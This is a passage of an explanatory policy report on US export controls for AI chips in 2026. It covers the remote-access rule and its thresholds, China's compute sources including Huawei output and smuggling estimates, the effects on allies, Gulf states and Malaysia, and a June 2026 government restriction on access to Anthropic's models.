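BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year under the rule, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't face a presumption of denial. But BIS can still deny an application after case-by-case review, and a company that gets a licence may still not make a sale. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow any imports.

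### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, which BIS confirmed in 2014. BIS had decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or controlled technology.

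Some exporters were also unsure whether chips that Chinese companies bought for their own data centres abroad still needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved this existing requirement to a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, that the requirement still applied. But genuine data centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

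BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the rental gap on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from embargoed countries. A company counts if either it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs. BIS reviews licence applications for these exports case by case.

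According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself, directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, over suspected export violations.

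### How much computing power is "significant"

A data centre needs a licence when it gives these customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, gives the method for adding up TPP in licence applications, which is to add the TPP of each chip. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 758

A data centre could therefore provide up to 758 H100s or H200s without a licence, or about 333 of the newer B200s.

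Leading companies have far more computing power than 758 H100s provide. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 2,300 times as much. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 14 years on 758 H100s running at 30% of peak speed.

Smaller projects remain possible under the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so its cluster had 2.7 times the permitted total. On 758 H800s, the most the threshold permits, the same training would take about five months instead of eight weeks. The reasoning stages of R1, which took 147,000 chip-hours, would take about eight days. The threshold is therefore much more effective at preventing the largest single-site pretraining runs than at preventing reinforcement learning on an existing model.

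According to Faegre Drinker (2025), one exception in the Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is lower and applies to giving customers from embargoed countries access to chips, not to buying them.

The threshold also applies to "linked data centres", to stop an operator from avoiding it by dividing chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies on the rules, describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator that gives Chinese customers 400 H100s at each of two linked sites needs a licence, because the total is 800.

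If the two sites were separate, each would be below the threshold. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, or 7,000 in total. It could not easily use them together for pretraining, but it could use them to serve customers or generate trial answers for reinforcement learning. How much of this the rule allows will depend on how strictly BIS interprets "linked".

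### Later changes of use and existing customers

A data centre might rent chips to a Chinese company a year after they were bought for European customers. The rule covers this too, because export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. The operator needs a licence before it exceeds the threshold, even if it wasn't involved in the original purchase.

A product made abroad can normally fall outside US export law if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also removes this exemption when companies know a controlled chip will serve a data centre covered by the rule. A server maker therefore can't avoid the requirement by adding enough foreign parts to an American chip.

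Data centres already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one, they must stop providing that much computing power or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is tight because export regulations normally give BIS and other agencies up to 90 days to decide an application. Even an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting for a decision at the deadline.

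Services used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, don't need a licence. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that companies using this exemption have to report to BIS. The exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models. An operator has to know what its customer is running, and cloud customers often keep that private.

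The rule also doesn't cover slower chips. It applies to chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b and to machines that contain them, and the H20's TPP and density are below the limits for both. Apparently, then, a foreign data centre could rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers without a licence under this rule. It would still have to obtain the chips, which Nvidia designed for sale in China.

The legal approach leaves another gap. BIS made the intended customer a reason to require a licence for the physical chip, but it did not declare cloud access itself to be an export. The requirement applies when a chip leaves the United States or its use changes abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in an American data centre. American cloud companies have to follow other restrictions on certain customers, but the new threshold seems to apply only outside the country.

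### Factory checks and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories, by leaving them fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip belongs to 3A090.a. Morrison Foerster explains that the remaining options depend on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A factory that can't overcome the presumption must treat the chip as needing a licence.

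BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the most ambitious of the chip rules. It set different conditions for different groups of countries and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. The Biden administration published it five days before leaving office. The Trump administration never enforced it, but most of it remained in the regulations until the November rule formally repealed it.

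The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several exceptions to it and the classification for model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that make such chips. The November rule also introduced a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

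### Objections and bills in Congress

Data centre operators' main objection is that the government changed its position after they had invested. For 17 years, BIS's published opinion was that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". If BIS believes that some of those deployments were already illegal, operators could face penalties for services they had thought were allowed. The firm recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres.

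BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to put rules into effect before consulting the public. Companies complained that earlier consultation and a longer delay would have prevented confusion over the October 2022 rule. BIS replied that even six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. This argument is reasonable for physical goods, which buyers can keep, but weaker for rented computing power, which they can't store, although a company could still use the extra months to finish training a model.

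Companies also complained in 2022 that the rules were too complex. They warned that small firms might break them by accident or refuse legal sales to be safe, and that Chinese suppliers might take the business American companies lost. In response, BIS simplified some calculations in 2023. The November 2026 rule is 132 pages long and requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, so companies are likely to complain about complexity again. China's government objects to the controls as a whole, and its Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes.

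Many members of Congress think the controls are still too weak. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. BIS has now restricted much of this access, but it can change or withdraw its own rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule, while only Congress can repeal a law. The bill could also let BIS regulate rentals that involve no movement or new use of a chip abroad.

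ABC News reports three other proposals in the Senate. One would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which could affect the H200. Another would ask the Commerce Department to track chips after their sale. The third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

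## Where Chinese developers get their computing power

Chinese developers use Nvidia chips bought before each ban, licensed imports, Chinese-made chips, rented data centres abroad and smuggled chips. Huawei's production is the best documented of these sources, at about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Smuggling is the most disputed, with estimates ranging from tens of thousands of chips to more than a million.

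An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, although its memory is faster than the H100's, so the unit undervalues chips that are mainly good at running trained models.

### Chips bought before a ban

Each new rule stopped further purchases but left Chinese companies with the chips they already had. They could buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent and an A800 as about a third of one. A million H20s would add only 150,000 H100-equivalents.

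The size of this stock is uncertain. *China's AI Chip Deficit* says Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Chris McGuire, who wrote the paper, is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and argues for keeping the controls. The revenue share suggests that Chinese companies bought a large number of chips, but it includes gaming chips and other products, so it can't be converted into H100-equivalents.

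### Licensed chips and Beijing's resistance

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of the licences that BIS granted from December 2025 through May 2026. The licences cover 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million for which companies sought approval, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000.

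If all these chips were H200s, they would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Huawei's whole production for 2026. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so far fewer may have reached China. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that in China "we have now dropped to zero".

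The Chinese government's resistance is part of the reason. McGuire considers its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, because China makes too few of its own to turn down foreign ones. The US government's later approval of the H200 fits this explanation. But if the Chinese government had only wanted better chips, it should have welcomed the H200 at once, and in February Nvidia still did not know whether China would allow its import.

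Beijing may also want to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

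### How Huawei's chips are made

A factory prints the processors for Huawei's Ascend chips on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A packaging company then joins the dies to memory. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips.

Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the most advanced machines, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Huawei can make up some of the difference with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies that work is

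yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. If D were 0.2, 26% of dies of 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45% of dies of 400 square millimetres. Huawei moved between roughly these sizes when it replaced the two large dies of its 2025 chip, the 910C, with two smaller ones in the 950. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, according to Tom's Hardware, while similar chips take about three months at TSMC.

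SMIC nevertheless has enough capacity for many more chips than Huawei makes. SemiAnalysis conservatively put its advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year. But Huawei has to share the capacity with makers of phone chips and with Cambricon, a Chinese rival that Tom's Hardware says is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories, which The Decoder reports could eventually rival SMIC's.

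High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck in China's AI chip supply chain. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that number to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei.

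So far, foreign parts have made up the shortfall. Before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. TSMC also made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these dies are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. That is plausible, because a 910C contains two dies and performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to DeepSeek researchers cited by McGuire. At that rate, 3 million dies would equal 900,000 H100s if none were lost in packaging.

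The next table shows how Epoch AI divides Huawei's estimated production of 1.5 million chips in 2026.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. The 950PR does not use HBM, which limits its memory bandwidth to 1.6 trillion bytes per second, less than half the H100's. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT, which has a bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second, for generating text.

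McGuire points out that the 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C, and suspects that SMIC and other Chinese factories can't make powerful chips in large numbers. Epoch AI says the 950 is slower because Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working ones from each wafer. In both accounts, SMIC's weaknesses limit the speed of each chip, even if memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

### Huawei's output and plans

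Outsiders have underestimated how many chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, largely from foreign parts. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 that year. McGuire treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption.

China's share of the world's computing power is still small. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a projection that Chinese production would fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. This closely matches McGuire's aggressive scenario, in which Huawei's share falls from about 5% to 4% and then 2%.

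In that scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 910C chips in 2025, equivalent on paper to about 640,000 H100s, and 4 million 950 chips in 2027, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. The total computing power of the chips it makes each year triples over that period, but Nvidia's grows more than sevenfold because Nvidia sells more chips and each one is much faster.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Even at the extremes of the estimate's error ranges, Huawei's output would be only 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. It would be less far behind in memory bandwidth, which is important for generating text, at 3.2% of Nvidia's total.

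More smuggled memory would not close the gap. If Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei could do better by 2030, when it makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

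In September 2026 Huawei announced that it plans to release two chips in 2027, the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei had earlier scheduled the 960 for the end of 2027. It plans to double performance with each generation, which would allow the 960 to match the H100, a chip from 2022.

Huawei tries to compensate for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its 950 system is designed to link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But Huawei's network can't connect every pair of chips at full speed at once, so performance depends on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. The Taiwanese news site SETN reports that Huawei has cut the planned 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, and quotes experts who blame shortages of production capacity and memory.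 Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun acknowledged that the company could hardly meet demand within China.

### Models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek already serves V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips, but training on them has proved harder. When it tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

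Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to CANN, the software for programming Ascend chips, which is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. CANN could improve as more developers use it. Chinese laboratories can't get enough Nvidia chips, so they have a strong incentive to find and fix CANN's faults, and their experience could help Huawei design better chips. DeepSeek plans to pretrain a frontier model on Huawei chips, which will test whether the software and chips have improved.

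### Renting in Southeast Asia

The Singapore-based company Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. At a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, its chair, Senator Tim Scott, referred to reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

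These reports don't give the number of chips, but the spending gives a rough idea of it. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, so $1 billion would buy 25,000 of them, or about 85,000 H100-equivalents. In practice, $1 billion would buy less computing power than that, because operators also pay for servers, networks and buildings, and Megaspeed probably bought many older chips. Still, a few billion dollars could buy more computing power than Huawei can make in 2026 with Chinese HBM.

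Chinese companies mostly rented computing power from others instead of building data centres abroad. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data centre outside China.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 disrupted this business within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects.

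Existing contracts may still be in force, since operators have until February to obtain licences. Some demand could move to the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Senators asked the Commerce Department in a letter on 12 November to address the use of American subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

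### Evidence of smuggling

Criminal cases provide the firmest evidence but cover few chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case about exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips.

The Megaspeed investigation could involve many more chips. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after finding signs that chips had been diverted, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list of companies it would not sell to, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but has not publicly alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia. Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Megaspeed blocked some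 attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a larger scale. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's statistics as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan.

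This explains how the gap can arise, but it doesn't show that the trade is illegal, because the category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely. Machines from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of the machines contain AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026. Licensed H200s can't explain these shipments, because those chips must go to China through the United States.

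Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade to be worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. If each server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. They would provide 220,000 H100-equivalents if all were H200s and about 750,000 if all were B300s. These numbers would be lower if the total includes any ordinary servers.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which could raise the total to 2 million H100-equivalents or more. In May 2025, RAND wrote that the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips.

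SemiAnalysis estimates smuggling by comparing the number of chips leaving the factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China. Any data centre it misses would make the estimate too high. The company sells this data, and outsiders can't check its private sources. Public trade statistics make large-scale smuggling likely, but they don't establish the 1.5 gigawatt figure. SemiAnalysis believes the largest flow passes through the United States, but some of the chips in that flow could be licensed exports.

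### Huang's change of position

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that Nvidia's chips were being diverted to China. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* reports that he said this during a dispute with Anthropic over export controls, and CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* describes him as having been certain it wasn't happening.

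On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In a written statement to the committee, he said that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

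According to the House committee that questioned Huang two days before the Senate hearing, he said only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) went further and said he had admitted that Nvidia itself smuggled chips.

Huang also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked who owned the company, Huang recalled a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. He said ownership was not why Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to the edited transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, and denied giving her confidential information. His admission matters because Nvidia benefits from looser controls and had reason to play down smuggling, but he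 did not estimate its scale.

### The total compared with American holdings

The table brings the estimates together. The smuggling range extends from the older estimates that RAND mentions to a conversion of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought before a ban | No reliable total |
| Licensed chips, December 2025 to May 2026 | 0 to about 880,000 |
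| Huawei chips made in 2025 and 2026 | About 1.5 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | Up to about 85,000 per $1 billion of chips |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Tens of thousands to about 2 million |

The sources of Chinese computing power for which a total is available add up to between 1.5 and 4.4 million H100-equivalents. This range excludes older Nvidia chips, rented capacity and Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI add up to about 6.1 million at the end of 2025. A year earlier, these five American developers already had more than the upper end of the Chinese range. Nvidia will make another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

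The Chinese total is also split among many more companies. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips, if they were all H200s and all arrived, would equal about 9% of OpenAI's holdings at the end of 2025. China has tried to make better use of what it has through a national network that shares computing power between regions, with a goal of 300 exaflops by 2025, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, so 300 exaflops would equal about 300,000 H100s if the goal refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

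Spending on data centres shows a similar imbalance. In December 2025 McGuire reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected them to invest nine times as much by 2027. McGuire blames the low Chinese spending on the shortage of chips.

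## Access to chips and models in other countries

Developers outside the United States and China also depend on American decisions, because US export law covers most of the AI chips they buy and American companies run many of the models they use. In late 2026, a French company can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, while a Malaysian company needs a licence to buy them. In June, customers in both countries lost access at the same time to Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's best public model.

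### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set conditions for selling advanced AI chips to every country. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The table shows the rule's three tiers.

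| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No national cap, and no licence for local companies that signed a certification |
| Middle group | Most other countries | Licences up to a national cap |
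| Embargoed countries | China, Iran, North Korea and others, with Macau treated the same way | Presumption of denial |

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 49,900

or about 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and then refuse further licences. A government that gave the United States formal assurances could get up to twice as much. Headquarters mattered as well as location, so an Indian company building a data centre in Germany would not have qualified for the allies' exemption.

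The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally have denied them to companies from outside the allied group. This threshold would have risen whenever a better open-weight model appeared, since restricting a model no better than one anyone can download achieves little. The threshold might have missed some of the best models, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

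Chip companies and several American allies protested. The rule would have limited sales to well over 100 countries, and it put 10 of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, under the cap. In its favour, the cap would have limited how many chips smugglers could divert through any one country. All five countries that BIS singled out over chip diversion in November 2026 had been in the middle tier.

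The caps never blocked a sale, because exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) links the timing to pressure on the secretary, Howard Lutnick, after reports that his department had ignored smuggling.

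Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as the seller reports the shipment. Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each order 10,000 H100s for data centres in Johor Bahru. The American company can receive its chips as soon as they are available, but the Malaysian company's supplier must first apply for a licence, and a decision can take 90 days.

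At $2 per chip-hour, the American company could earn up to $43 million in those 90 days, while the Malaysian company would earn nothing from its order. Because BIS might refuse the licence, the Malaysian company could not promise customers an opening date, and lenders would probably charge it more. Both companies would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

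The exclusion makes some sense as a security measure, because US authorities can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But American ownership doesn't rule out smuggling, and SemiAnalysis believes that the largest flow of smuggled chips passes through the United States itself. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American end users as well as American buyers, so a local company, in Malaysia for example, could apparently still build and power a data centre and rent it to an American company that owns the chips.

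### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates negotiated its chip supply with the US government. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe a framework agreement for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 current chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so the campus could run about 2.8 to 3.8 million chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, the country could have licensed the equivalent of 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or 100,000 with government assurances.

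In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the whole campus. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion, so the whole campus would cost about $200 billion. The Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024.

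Saudi Arabia is following a similar path through its state-backed company HUMAIN, which plans to spend more than $100 billion and reach 2,200 megawatts of capacity, enough for 1.2 to 1.7 million chips. Both countries have money and energy, but they still need American licences for the chips.

### Mistral and Europe

Mistral, the French developer, needs no such agreement. France was in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, and since the rule's repeal French companies have not needed a licence for Nvidia's chips. Mistral's main disadvantage is that it has less capital. In September 2025 it announced a €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) funding round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, whereas Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

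Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price, Mistral's $2 billion funding round would buy a cluster of 40,000 to 67,000 chips and leave nothing for staff. Mistral can also borrow money or rent chips, so the round doesn't set a firm limit on its computing power. But all 50 of the top-ranked models in an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came from the United States or China, which suggests that access to chips is not enough to produce a leading model.

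The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single xAI site with about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, though this matters less than the cost of the chips. If the difference were $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 150-megawatt cluster would cost about $105 million more a year, compared with the billions it costs to build the cluster.

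### Malaysia

Malaysia became a large data centre host by attracting foreign companies, many of which serve Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country approved another 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved.

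Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, says the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly five times that of the planned Emirati campus. These figures overstate Malaysia's position in AI because AsiaOne describes the 117 as approved projects, so some may not be running yet, and because many Malaysian data centres serve social media and online shopping, which need few advanced chips.

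The November rule has made investors more cautious. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that money had not left the market but that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, speaking anonymously, said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager gave no data but said that operators often reserve electricity long before they have customers and set aside half of it for Chinese clients.

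Malaysia has little room to resist, since the United States is its largest foreign investor. Within days of the rule's announcement, Johari told operators to comply. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist on 24 November, the Malaysian government told data centres not to serve them. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is also considering its own law on data centres and their chips.

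According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not apply it to Chinese or other foreign companies. This condition is part of wider trade talks and is separate from the November licence requirement, which covers chips entering Malaysia. Malaysia can't change that requirement by refusing to agree to it.

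### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

The Diffusion Rule would have controlled copies of a model's weights. In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted the use of models running on American companies' servers. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before foreign persons anywhere, including those living in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave users access to their full hacking abilities.

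Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Companies that used them through the large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards.

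Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Until then, the US government had not generally treated foreign use of American software over the internet as an export. It still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export, so a foreign company could need a licence to use an American model but not to rent the American chips that run it.

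### National AI and open-weight models as insurance

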